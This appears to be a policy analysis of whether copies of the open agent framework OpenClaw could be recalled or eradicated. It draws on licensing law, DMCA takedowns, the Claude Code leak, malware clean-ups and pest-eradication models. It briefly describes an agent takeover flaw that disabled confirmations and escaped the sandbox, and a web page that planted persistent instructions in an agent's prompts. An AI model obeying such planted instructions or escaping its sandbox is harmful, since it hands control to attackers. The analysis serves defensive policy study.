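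Broomrape seeds in the soil were a large part of the problem. They sprout only when moist, at the right temperature and close to the root of a suitable plant, and some survive for decades. Farmers could stop broomrape from producing new seed by killing the plants it feeds on, but the old seed remained. Fumigating with methyl bromide would destroy the old seed too, but it would have cost about A$20,000 a hectare, or about A$149 million for all 7,450 infested hectares.

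PIRSA also blames the number of properties involved and the difficulty of spotting the plants. A police dog handler trained a Labrador to sniff them out, but the dog found only some of them. The case for eradication had also weakened, because nobody had seen significant crop losses in the area and genetic tests in 2011 identified the weed as a less aggressive relative of the one the authorities had feared.

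### Seeds in the soil and code on a disk

Stopping every running copy of OpenClaw would still leave saved copies, which a search for running agents would miss and which someone could start later. Similarly, killing every visible broomrape plant leaves seeds that can lie unnoticed in the soil until conditions suit them. An owner can also use identity files to bring back a particular agent.

Farmers can eradicate a weed by preventing new seed from forming and waiting for the seeds already in the soil to run out. Some die each year, and others sprout. If half the seeds in a field died or sprouted every two years, a million would fall to about one in 40 years.

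Running a program doesn't use up the file, and copying it takes seconds. Old code can stop working as the services it depends on change, but someone can repair it. The owner can also move the file or send it to someone else, whereas a broomrape seed needs wind, sheep or farm machinery to carry it.

### What a blank survey proves

Nobody can search everywhere, so people have to infer that a species has been eradicated when surveys find nothing. The more likely a survey was to find a survivor if there was one, the stronger this evidence is.

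Let *s* be the chance that survivors remain before the surveys start, and *d* the chance that a single survey finds at least one of them. After *k* blank surveys, the chance that survivors remain is

*s*(1 − *d*)^*k* / [*s*(1 − *d*)^*k* + (1 − *s*)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that survivors remain before the first survey (*s* = 0.5), and each survey has a 60% chance of finding them if they do (*d* = 0.6). Out of 1,000 such campaigns, 500 leave survivors. The first survey misses them in 200 of these campaigns, the first two in 80, and all three in 32. The 500 successful campaigns also have three blank surveys. Survivors therefore remain in 32 of the 532 campaigns with three blank surveys, or 6%.

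If each survey had only a 20% chance of finding survivors, three surveys that found none would leave a 34% chance that some remained. It would take 13 such surveys to give more assurance than three with a 60% chance of detection. The thoroughness of the removal matters too. If it had already reduced the chance of survivors to 10%, three surveys that found none at 60% detection would lower it to 0.7%.

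The formula assumes that each survey has a fresh chance of finding whatever the last one missed, which is often untrue. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that any survivors are somewhere the surveys never look, such as an employee's home server. Three blank surveys would then leave a 20% chance of survivors instead of 6%, and further blank surveys could never bring it below about 17%. In Darwin, the survivors that revealed the eradication was incomplete were on a boat, not at the sites the divers were monitoring.

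Small doubts also add up across many areas. If a team is 95% sure that each of ten areas is clear, there is a 40% chance that it is wrong about at least one.

Authorities often wait for a fixed period, suited to the species, before declaring eradication. For insects, Tobin and colleagues required two to three generations without a detection. California's weed biologists waited three years, and the broomrape programme required 12. These rules work if any survivors would be detected within that time. Survivors that multiply become easier to find, so waiting would help with agents that start further agents. But a file on a disk might go undetected for as long as the disk lasts, so no waiting period can show that the last copy has gone.

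### How agents measure up

The table gives rough judgements of how well each of the three agent populations meets the five conditions, with the whole world as the area to clear. Agents that start further agents come closest, mainly because no large population of them is known to exist and few people would defend one.

Eradication would be more feasible on a smaller scale. A company that controls its own laptops can search them all, delete the framework and block anyone from reinstalling it, much as a grower can clear a greenhouse and control what comes in.

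| Condition | Copies of the code | Running agents | Agents that start further agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces reproduction | No: one surviving copy can supply any number of new ones | Doubtful: OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new agents a week in July 2026 | Possibly: nobody has confirmed a population that replaces its own losses |
| No new individuals get in | No: anyone with a private copy can publish it again | No: owners can reinstall the framework and restore their identity files | No: anyone with the code can release more |
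| The method can reach every individual | No: many copies are on private or offline disks | Partly: companies can cut off agents that use their models or servers, but not an open-weight model on a home computer | Partly: the same limits apply, and descendants may be in several countries |
| Searchers can find the last survivors | No: a stored file sends no messages and uses no processing power | Partly: an agent is active, but can look like an ordinary web application | Partly: a few would be hard to notice, but they would become easier to find if they multiplied |
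| Money and authority last | No: the licence lets people keep their copies, and no authority covers every country | Doubtful: most owners chose their agents and would object | More likely: ownerless agents would have few defenders, though the work would cross borders |

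## Can published agent code be withdrawn?

The maintainers of an open agent framework can delete their own copy of the code, but they generally can't withdraw the copies other people hold. The licence gives them no right to do so, and they can't reach many of the copies. After Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026, takedown notices cleared thousands of repositories from GitHub in a day, but AI tools produced a rewritten version overnight. Removing the official copy would still make a framework harder to find and install, and could reduce the number of new users for a while.

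### Where the copies are

If the OpenClaw foundation decided to withdraw its software, it could delete the main repository within minutes, but the forks would remain because GitHub keeps the forks of a public repository when the owner deletes the original. A fork normally contains the project's history as well as its current code, so its holder could republish old versions too.

Many users get OpenClaw from npm, a public registry of ready-to-install software packages. Authors can freely remove a package from npm only during its first 72 hours. After that, they can remove it only if it meets several conditions, including fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. That rules out anything popular, so the foundation would have to ask npm to remove OpenClaw.

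Other copies sit on mirrors, which are duplicate download sites, and in archives. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, collects public code to preserve it. Companies often store the packages they use on their own servers, and individuals have copies on laptops and backup drives. Nobody has a full list of these places, so the foundation couldn't ask every holder to delete the code.

### What the licence allows

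OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone who obtains the code use, change and republish it, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence has no end date and no clause that lets the author cancel it. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, describes such licences as irrevocable. The GPL, another common licence, is irrevocable only for people who keep to its terms, which include sharing the source code of any modified version they distribute. A company that refuses to do so loses its permission, but everyone else keeps theirs.

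Some lawyers have questioned whether a licence that costs nothing is binding, and the MIT licence does not contain the word "irrevocable". But in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court recognised that programmers can benefit economically from sharing code for free, which weakens the argument that they get nothing in return. A foundation that tried to revoke the licence would also need the agreement of contributors, because OpenClaw has more than 2,000 of them and they generally own the copyright in what they wrote unless they have signed it away.

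The foundation could publish future versions on stricter terms, but people could keep developing the last version released under the old terms. When the company behind the database Redis tightened its licence in March 2024, outside developers used the earlier code to launch a rival, Valkey, just over a week later.

The version of California's bill SB 1000 under debate in July 2026 would require companies that license generative AI systems to end a licensee's permission within 72 hours of learning that the licensee had altered the system so that it broke the state's transparency rules. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable.

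Kühn replied that a company could release code under the MIT licence with an added term allowing termination. That may work for new releases, but code already published under the plain MIT licence has no such term. SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Ending someone's permission to use code doesn't delete their copy of it, whatever a law requires of the licence.

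### How a takedown works

The usual way to remove code from GitHub is to send a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects websites from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they follow a set procedure for removing the material. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, the copyright owner must identify the original work and the infringing files, and swear under penalty of perjury that the complaint is true. GitHub checks that the notice is complete but mostly leaves the two sides to settle whether the claim is valid. The person who posted the code can send a counter notice, and GitHub then restores the code within 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court.

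GitHub used to disable forks automatically when it disabled the repository they came from. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that forks can differ from the original in important ways, so the company began requiring complainants to investigate and list each one. For networks of more than 100 repositories, GitHub may still disable the whole network if the complainant has reviewed a representative number of forks and swears that all or most of the forks infringe. This saves a great deal of work, but one wrong statement can lead GitHub to disable thousands of lawful projects.

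In 2025, GitHub processed DMCA takedown notices that affected 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. There were 2,661 notices, an average of about 18 repositories per notice. Two months accounted for nearly half of the repositories, which suggests a few very large complaints. The number of affected repositories was up from 31,151 the year before, but it was less than 0.01% of the 518 million projects GitHub hosted.

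A copyright complaint would not help much against an ordinary copy of OpenClaw. The complainant has to swear to a good-faith belief that the copyright owner didn't authorise the use, and the MIT licence authorises it. The foundation could complain about a copy that lacks the licence text, but the holder could fix this by restoring it. The danger an agent poses is not grounds for a copyright complaint. GitHub could remove OpenClaw under its own rules or on a government's order, but when code breaks only a local law, GitHub blocks it only where that law applies.

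### What happened in earlier cases

Owners and authorities tried to withdraw published code long before agent frameworks existed. DeCSS, a small program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, appeared online in October 1999. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, and in August 2000 a New York court barred it from offering the program or linking to sites that did. Other people kept circulating the code. Some printed it on T-shirts, and one programmer found a prime number whose digits encoded it. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against another publisher, partly because the code had spread so widely that it was probably no longer a trade secret. Nobody knows how many copies were taken down, but free software that does the same job is still easy to find.

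The RIAA, a music industry group, had less success with youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. In October 2020 GitHub removed the main repository and 17 forks after the RIAA complained that the program bypassed copy protection. GitHub decided the complaint was wrong and restored the project 24 days later. The maintainers had meanwhile released new versions elsewhere. The repository is still on GitHub, although TorrentFreak notes that similar complaints took down the project's website.

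Tornado Cash is a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 8 August 2022, after criminals had used it to launder money, and GitHub removed its repositories and suspended its developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, republished the code for teaching and research. In September the Treasury said that Americans could lawfully copy and discuss the code, and GitHub restored the repositories. A court ruled against the sanctions in November 2024, and the Treasury lifted them in March 2025. The core programs ran on the Ethereum blockchain throughout, and nobody could delete them.

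When Meta announced LLaMA, a group of language models, on 24 February 2023, it offered the parameters only to researchers who applied. A week later someone posted them for download by BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central site. Meta sent takedown notices, including one to GitHub about a script that fetched the files. But within about a week of the leak, a programmer published software that ran the smaller models on a laptop. In July Meta let the public download the next version, Llama 2.

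The owners and authorities in these cases had legal grounds that the OpenClaw foundation would lack, because none of them had given everyone permission to republish the material. (Tornado Cash's developers had, but they weren't the ones trying to withdraw the code.) Even so, none of the four attempts took the software out of circulation.

### The Claude Code leak

The closest case to an agent framework is Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's models to tools so that they can write and run software. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a version on npm that accidentally included a source map, a file that made the compressed, hard-to-read code readable again. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) counts 512,000 lines of code in 1,906 files. The leak didn't include the models. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports a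 similar exposure in February 2025.

Anthropic had already used takedown notices against copies of Claude Code. In March 2025, it complained about one repository and listed fewer than 200 of its forks (Anthropic, 2025). GitHub applied its exception for large fork networks and disabled all 438 repositories in the network. Another notice that month covered 15 more (Anthropic, 2025). Some of the listed forks had new names, such as "gemini-code" and "dune-cli", but GitHub's records still linked them to the original. If someone downloads the files and uploads them as a new project, GitHub has no record of that link.

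The source code Anthropic leaked in 2026 was on GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). By the next day, GitHub had disabled more than 8,100 repositories at Anthropic's request. Most of them were lawful, including many forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which anyone may fork. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one fork that contained no leaked code, only a developer's edit to a skill.

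Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its takedown request to one repository and 96 forks (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). About 99% of the repositories that GitHub had disabled fell outside the narrower request, so the figure of 8,100 isn't a count of leaked copies, although The Innovation Attorney treats it as one. Other copies were on decentralised platforms, which have no single operator who could remove them.

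Overnight, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python, and published the result as Claw Code. It gained 100,000 stars faster than any earlier project on GitHub. It was still online when Jenkins wrote on 30 April, and a later copy is 96.2% Rust, another programming language.

The overnight version was a partial replacement for 512,000 lines of code. In an early description of *Claw Code*, Jin calls it a working foundation and promises a much more capable version. Jin also calls it a "clean-room" rewrite. Traditionally, that means one team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from the description. Jin, however, describes a single session that went from reading the original's structure to producing the new program.

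No court has decided whether that makes Claw Code an unlawful copy. Jenkins also questions whether Anthropic owns a copyright in Claude Code at all. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of it, and US law doesn't protect work that a machine created on its own. Ownership may depend on how much the company's programmers shaped the result. The same doubt would apply to an open framework that agents had largely written.

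### When is a rewrite still the same program?

To remove every copy of a program, a host needs a way to recognise the copies. The simplest way is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. But changing OpenClaw's timer from 30 minutes to 31 would give that file a completely different hash. Better tools compare the structure of the code and ignore names, comments and spacing. They can catch a copy with new names, but most miss a translation into another programming language.

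A host could instead compare what programs do, but many agent frameworks run the same basic loop between a model and its tools. The table shows roughly how well each method would work.

| Program | Same hash? | Similar structure? | Similar behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy with new names | No | Yes | Yes |
| Translation into another language | No | Usually not | Yes |
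| Rewrite with different features | No | No | Partly |
| Independent rival | No | No | Partly |

None of the three methods distinguishes between the last two rows. A test loose enough to flag a thorough rewrite will also flag programs written by people who never saw the original.

Even a very accurate test for disguised rewrites of a framework would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of GitHub's 518 million projects are such rewrites. A test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would find 990 rewrites and flag about 518,000 unrelated projects. Reviewers would have to check more than 500 projects for each real rewrite.

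Translating a large program into another language used to take months, so many people would give up if a takedown forced them to do it. AI has made a first version much less work to produce, and developers can improve on it while lawyers are still arguing about that version. They may not even need the original code, because an AI tool could work from the manual and a list of features.

An authority could avoid the problem by extending the recall from OpenClaw to every program that does the same things, including Hermes Agent, ZeroClaw and many commercial products. That would go beyond copyright, which protects how code is written but not what it does.

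### What removing the official copy could achieve

Most people get software from the easiest source, so removing that source can have a large and immediate effect. In March 2016, a programmer withdrew left-pad from npm after a dispute over the name of another package. Left-pad was 11 lines long and added characters to the start of a piece of text, but it had about 2.5 million downloads a month because other packages relied on it. Without it, software builds failed around the world. Somebody published a replacement within minutes, but many programs requested the exact version that had been removed, and npm restored it after about two and a half hours.

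The disruption caused by removing a popular package shows how strongly people and programs depend on a default source. A host might reverse the withdrawal because it harms people who have done nothing wrong.

Tornado Cash provides some evidence about use over a longer period. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the money flowing into the service fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions, even though the underlying programs were as available as ever. Removing the code from GitHub probably explains little of that drop, because the sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the service and its main website went offline.

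OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new agents a week in July 2026. If removing the official downloads put off 80% of new users and the rest found a copy elsewhere, that number would fall to 900,000. If unofficial copies became as easy to find after four weeks as the official downloads had been, the withdrawal would have prevented or delayed about 14 million installations. The 80% and the four weeks are invented, and nobody has published before-and-after figures for a withdrawn agent framework. GitHub's annual totals don't fill this gap, because they count removed repositories rather than people who stopped using the code.

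Publicity from removing code could reduce the benefit of removing it. Claw Code attracted its 100,000 stars while Anthropic was removing copies of the leaked code, though the leak itself would have drawn attention anyway. An owner may also have to keep removing successors. Nintendo had hundreds of repositories and forks removed from GitHub in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*, including those of Suyu, Sudachi and Torzu. These projects followed the closure of Yuzu, a program for playing Nintendo Switch games on other devices. More successors appeared in 2025.

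Unofficial copies can be dangerous. OECD's *Claude Code Source Leak Exploited to Spread Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes how criminals responded to the Claude Code leak by posting repositories that claimed to contain the code but installed malware. One program stole passwords, and another let outsiders route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. If OpenClaw's official downloads disappeared, people who still wanted it would be easy targets for the same trick.

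Withdrawal would also cut existing installations off from official updates, including security fixes. Their numbers would fall as old copies stopped working, but an attacker who found a new flaw could exploit it on every machine that still ran the software. Before closing, the foundation could publish a last update that fixed known flaws and switched off the riskiest features. This update would reach only owners who installed it themselves or had automatic updates turned on.

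## Can running copies be cleared from many machines?

Police and security researchers have disabled malicious programs on hundreds of thousands of machines at once, sometimes within a day. They have rarely cleared every machine, and some outbreaks returned because someone still had the code or another way to spread it. OpenClaw would be harder to clear than most malicious programs because most owners want it on their machines and it has no central server that an authority could take over.

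Deleting every copy of OpenClaw from GitHub wouldn't stop the agents already running. Stopping those requires a hosting company to switch off the server, a network operator to block the connection, or the owner to uninstall the program.

How long an agent stays stopped depends largely on the owner. Suppose a hosting company shuts down two servers, one running an agent that its owner uses every day and the other running an agent that a hacker installed. The first owner can restore the agent's identity files from a backup and have it running on another company's server within an hour. The second owner probably won't want the agent back.

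### Four earlier clean-ups

The campaigns against four well-known malicious programs each met some of the conditions for eradication but not all of them.

The Conficker worm began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. Infected machines checked for instructions at new web addresses that the worm generated each day, 250 of them in the early versions. Security companies, researchers and internet registries formed the Conficker Working Group, which worked out the addresses in advance and registered them. The worm's author could no longer use those addresses to control the machines.

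In October 2009, the group's servers recorded connections from about seven million internet addresses. The group could easily find infected machines but couldn't make their owners clean them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group took over the addresses, and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. If the two counts are roughly comparable, the infected population halved about every two years. The campaign failed the third condition because it had no method that could reach every individual.

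WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within a few days in May 2017. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got a reply. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins found the address in the code and registered it on the first day for about $10. After that, most new copies shut down before they could spread or encrypt anything.

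This kill switch met the first condition, because it cut reproduction almost to nothing. But it didn't remove the worm from any machine or repair the flaw, and it didn't stop copies that couldn't reach the web address. In December 2018, the security company Kryptos Logic, which by then ran the web address, recorded connections from more than 630,000 internet addresses in a week. One machine can use several internet addresses, so WannaCry hadn't necessarily grown. Still, many dormant copies remained, and somebody had to keep the web address working to stop them from spreading. A WannaCry variant had already halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that August, after staff connected a new machine without scanning it for viruses.

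The Mirai malware took over cameras, home routers and video recorders by trying about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that the resulting botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one person's control, peaked at about 600,000 devices in late 2016. Restarting a device removed Mirai, because it existed only in the device's memory. Unless the owner also changed the password, another infected device could take it over again within minutes.

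One of Mirai's creators published its source code in September 2016, so the campaign against it could never prevent new copies from appearing. All three creators pleaded guilty in December 2017, but other people had already released variants that tried new passwords and exploited new flaws. In 2025 Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's code, launched an attack of 29.7 terabits a second, almost 50 times the size of Mirai's first famous attack. Of the four cases, this is the most relevant to open agent frameworks because their code is public from the start.

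The Emotet malware spread through e-mail attachments and let other criminals' programs onto the machines it infected. US prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. After police from eight countries seized Emotet's servers that January, German police used them to send infected machines a new module, which deleted Emotet on 25 April without the owners having to do anything.

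The police could therefore reach almost every infected machine that was online, which the Conficker Working Group never could. But they hadn't caught everyone involved. In November 2021, another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on machines it already controlled. By March 2022, researchers at the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected machines in 179 countries. Emotet's e-mail campaigns had largely stopped by mid-2023, after Microsoft began blocking the kind of document script they used. Blocking those scripts probably did more lasting good than deleting Emotet from infected machines, because it made new infections harder.

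### How many OpenClaw installations can scanners see?

Companies that scan the internet can count exposed OpenClaw control panels, the web pages from which owners manage their agents, but they can't count every agent. Most of these panels still ask for an access code, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. If an owner has set up a panel badly, an outsider can read every password the agent uses and alter the messages its owner sees, as Krebs on Security explains.

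The table below gives the main counts for 2026. The figures from the scanning company Censys come from its own post and two articles about its annual report: Pogorelec's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) and Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026). The figures from SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). The other two rows draw on *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, and CyberDesserts' blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

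| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Whose scan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | Censys | Pogorelec |
| Late January | About 1,000 | Censys | Censys |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Censys |
| 3 February | About 6,800 to 17,590, depending on the method | Hunt.io | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* |
| About 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Infosecurity Magazine |
| By 12 February | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Constantinescu |
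| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys, four ports only | CyberDesserts |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Censys | Pogorelec |
| July | More than 54,000 | Censys | Sabin |

Much of the disagreement comes from how scanners recognise a panel. Hunt.io found 17,590 panels by searching for the page's title, but only about 6,800 when it searched two ports (numbered channels for network connections) for an exact match to the page's contents. Fewer than half of the 17,590 panels used OpenClaw's default port, so any search limited to that port would miss the rest.

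The project's name changes also made copies harder to count. On 31 January, Censys searched for panels titled Clawdbot or Moltbot, but not yet for ones titled OpenClaw. The total also depends on whether installations or internet addresses are counted, since the 40,214 installations SecurityScorecard counted shared only 28,663 addresses.

SecurityScorecard's count passed 135,000 on the same day that other outlets were reporting much lower figures from the company. The number of copies is unlikely to have tripled within hours, so a broader search seems a better explanation than the alarming growth Constantinescu sees. Some of the increase may still have been growth. Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy* mentions a later claim of more than 220,000.

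Claw Times reports an even larger figure from Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, who searched Censys' data during an interview in March and found almost 500,000 installations, up from 230,000 a week earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the 63,070 that CyberDesserts found in Censys' data at the end of the month, or with Censys' own count of 85,478 a week later. Maor's search probably matched many results that weren't separate OpenClaw panels.

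Censys' counts show that exposure rose steeply until at least early April, then fell by more than a third by July. CyberDesserts reports that exposure fell by 53% between February and the end of March, but this is a less reliable guide to the trend because it compares SecurityScorecard's count with a narrower search of Censys' data.

Nobody organised a clean-up that would explain the fall. Some owners may have lost interest, while others may have hidden their panels without stopping their agents. As CyberDesserts points out, an owner who closes the port or connects through a private tunnel disappears from the count while the agent keeps running. A falling count is therefore weak evidence that agents are being removed.

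The exposed panels are also likely to be a small share of all running agents. July's 54,000 panels would be only about one in 12 even on the low estimate of 640,000 running agents, which assumes that agents last a day on average.

### A flaw and its fix

In early 2026, an attacker could take over an OpenClaw agent by getting its owner to open a malicious link that exploited a flaw known as CVE-2026-25253. According to MITRE (2026), which catalogues such flaws, the link made the owner's browser connect to the agent's gateway. The attacker could then turn off the agent's confirmation requests, escape from its isolated environment and run commands on the owner's computer. The whole attack took milliseconds. Because it went through the owner's browser, it could also threaten agents whose panels weren't exposed to the internet.

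According to Techzine, the maintainers fixed the flaw in a version released on 29 January, three days before the date MITRE gives for the attack's disclosure. As with Conficker and WannaCry, a fix was available before most people knew of the danger. But Techzine reports that most of the exposed installations in SecurityScorecard's study were running older versions.

The panels' titles give a rough idea of how quickly owners updated, because older versions kept the project's older names. In Hunt.io's data from 3 February, 8.8% of panels had the OpenClaw name. Rao's *42,900 OpenClaw Exposed Control Panels and Why You Should Care* reports a share of 22% in a larger set of panels from about a week later. The two sets came from different scans, and first-time installations would have raised the share even if no existing owner had updated.

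Estimates of how many installations were vulnerable also need to be read with care. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* describes more than 17,500 panels as vulnerable to this flaw, but Hunt.io identified them by title and didn't check their versions. Its description of the flaw, as a page that gave out stored passwords to anyone who asked, also differs from MITRE's. According to Penligent, SecurityScorecard judged that about 15,200 of 42,900 addresses, or 35%, were open to remote takeover. Infosecurity Magazine's figure is higher, at 63% of installations, probably because it covers more kinds of weakness.

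Evidence from similar software suggests many owners update slowly unless something frightens them. One example is n8n, a program that connects AI models to other services. Among exposed n8n servers whose version Censys could read, 76% were running a release with at least one critical flaw, and the typical server was about four months out of date (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*).

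Owners of Cleo, a file-transfer product, were even slower to update at first. In a typical month before late October 2024, only 1.9% of its exposed servers moved to a newer version. At that rate, it would take three years for half of them to update. After a critical flaw was announced, the rate rose to 38.4%, and by January, after reports that criminals were using such flaws, 63% had upgraded. Attacks do seem to prompt owners who are paying attention to update.

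Some servers still don't get updated. Across Cleo and three other products, the share of servers running the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less in more than two years. Pogorelec suggests that people have probably abandoned these machines. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), which tracked five flaws in a program for running language models on one's own computer, attributes most of the improvement to changes in the population of servers. The average version can get newer as new servers appear and old ones go offline, even while many neglected machines stay as they were.

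Updating OpenClaw once isn't enough, either. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 security advisories published for it between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that a later outside audit found 24 more flaws, two of them serious, which the maintainers fixed in new releases. Many of these flaws were probably minor, and the list of fixes is long partly because people are looking for flaws. But an owner who last updated in January would have been missing hundreds of fixes by summer.

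An update also doesn't undo what an attacker has already done. MITRE describes a separate attack in which a malicious web page planted lasting instructions in an agent's future prompts, which let the attacker keep sending it commands. Updating the program might fix the vulnerability but leave those instructions in place. Someone would also have to check the agent's identity files to clean it properly.

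### What happens after a 99% clearance

Suppose a campaign clears 99% of 40,000 installations, leaving 400. If the remaining population then doubles repeatedly, the number of doublings it needs to recover is

log₂(40,000/400) = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

If the 400 remaining installations double every month, they will be back to 40,000 in less than seven months. OpenClaw has grown much faster. Censys' count went from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, doubling at least once every 1.6 days on average. At that speed, the return to 40,000 would take about 11 days.

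A more thorough campaign would gain little time. Clearing 99.9% would leave 40 installations and delay the recovery by only another 3.3 doublings. The campaign would have to continue indefinitely to prevent a recovery. If the number of installations doubled every week, for example, the campaign would have to remove half of them every week to keep the number steady.

This calculation suits a worm, or agents that start other agents, because every new copy comes from an existing one. The outbreak ends if a campaign removes the last copy and nobody releases another.

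Most OpenClaw agents start because a person installs them, so their numbers don't depend on survivors in the same way. Suppose people put 500 new agents online every day and none of them stop. A population of 40,000 would take about 79 days to recover from a 99% clearance and 80 days to recover from a complete one. Removing the last 400 agents would delay the recovery by less than a day, so the effort would be better spent on making new installations safer or less common.

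### Willing and unwilling hosts

Someone who installed OpenClaw and wants to keep it is a willing host. The Cline users who got it through a poisoned update were unwilling hosts, like the owners of machines infected with Emotet. Unwilling hosts will usually cooperate with a clean-up but may not know their machines need one, while willing hosts know about the agent and may refuse to remove it.

The distinction can be unclear when an attacker hijacks an agent that its owner chose to install. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier break-ins, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The owner of a hijacked agent would want help removing the attacker but might be angry if the helper also deleted the agent.

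Automatic updates work best on machines whose owners want the agent, because an update can make the agent safer without removing it. SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's exposure partly on a default setting that let the gateway accept connections from any network, but Censys describes the default as accepting connections only from the owner's machine. If SecurityScorecard was right, an update that changed the setting could have closed many exposed panels at once. But an update that disabled the agent would give owners a reason to switch to a fork.

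When an agent is running on a machine whose owner didn't want it, the update that helps is often an update to a different program. Microsoft has used Windows updates to distribute a tool that removes common malicious software, and a Cline update could in principle have removed the unwanted OpenClaw. This fails if the machine no longer gets updates. Conficker switched off automatic updates on the computers it infected, which helps explain why it lasted so long.

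Remote disabling worked against Emotet because infected machines received commands from servers that the police could seize. By contrast, each owner controls their own OpenClaw gateway. Claw Times noted in March that the software had no central kill switch and no way to update every installation at once. Adding a switch would be dangerous because anyone who stole control of it could stop or hijack every agent connected to it. Some owners would also remove the switch, which the licence allows.

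Even an owner's controls may not take effect immediately. One lesson of the outside audit was that an agent's permissions need to be rechecked during a long task. Otherwise, the agent might keep using access its owner has already withdrawn.

Courts can authorise removal without each owner's consent, at least from infected machines. Since 2016, US federal rules have let one judge approve a remote search of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used such warrants to delete PlugX, a program that Chinese hackers used for spying, from 4,258 American computers. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and French investigators had found a way to send that command.

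The Cline machines might have qualified for a similar warrant, because the rule covers computers that someone has damaged without permission, but a parent's computer running an agent that watches for school e-mails would not. Even with a warrant, investigators might have to break into each installation separately, because OpenClaw has no shared server from which they could send a delete command. They would have most success where owners hadn't installed the latest security fixes.

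A warrant also has geographical limits. About half of the installations that CyberDesserts counted in March were on servers belonging to the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. An American court could do little about those without China's help.

Hosting companies may be able to do more than courts. When Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses it had found, 98.6% belonged to hosting or cloud companies, and DigitalOcean, Alibaba and Tencent accounted for about three-quarters of them. These companies know who pays for each server, so they can pass on a warning. The owners of exposed industrial equipment are much harder to contact. According to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), about 70% of that equipment is on consumer and mobile networks, where public records often identify only the telephone or internet company.

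The sample overstates how much hosting companies could achieve, because scanners usually can't see agents on home computers, which sit behind routers. But for agents on rented servers, a company could warn every customer whose installation was out of date, then suspend those who never replied. Many of the suspended agents would be ones that people had tried once and forgotten, so few owners would object. The company would sometimes suspend an agent still in use, since one that does its job unattended every morning can also look abandoned.

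## What can still be restricted once the code is everywhere?

A running agent needs a language model, a machine and usually some money. Other people supply most of these, and they can refuse to do so even after the code has spread too widely to recall. Some restrictions can take effect within a day, but they last only as long as someone enforces them, and many don't affect an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer. Legal powers to order a recall mostly apply to companies that sell AI products, and probably don't cover people who share a framework for free.

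### Slowing the spongy moth

When biologists give up on eradicating a species, they often try to slow its spread. One of the best-documented attempts is against the spongy moth, whose caterpillars strip the leaves from oaks and many other trees. An amateur entomologist accidentally released it in Massachusetts in 1868 or 1869, and it now occupies about a third of its potential range in the United States. *Slow the Spread* (Coleman and Liebhold, 2023) describes a strategy that varies by zone. Officials suppress outbreaks where the moth is common, slow its advance along the edge of that area, and eradicate new colonies far beyond it.

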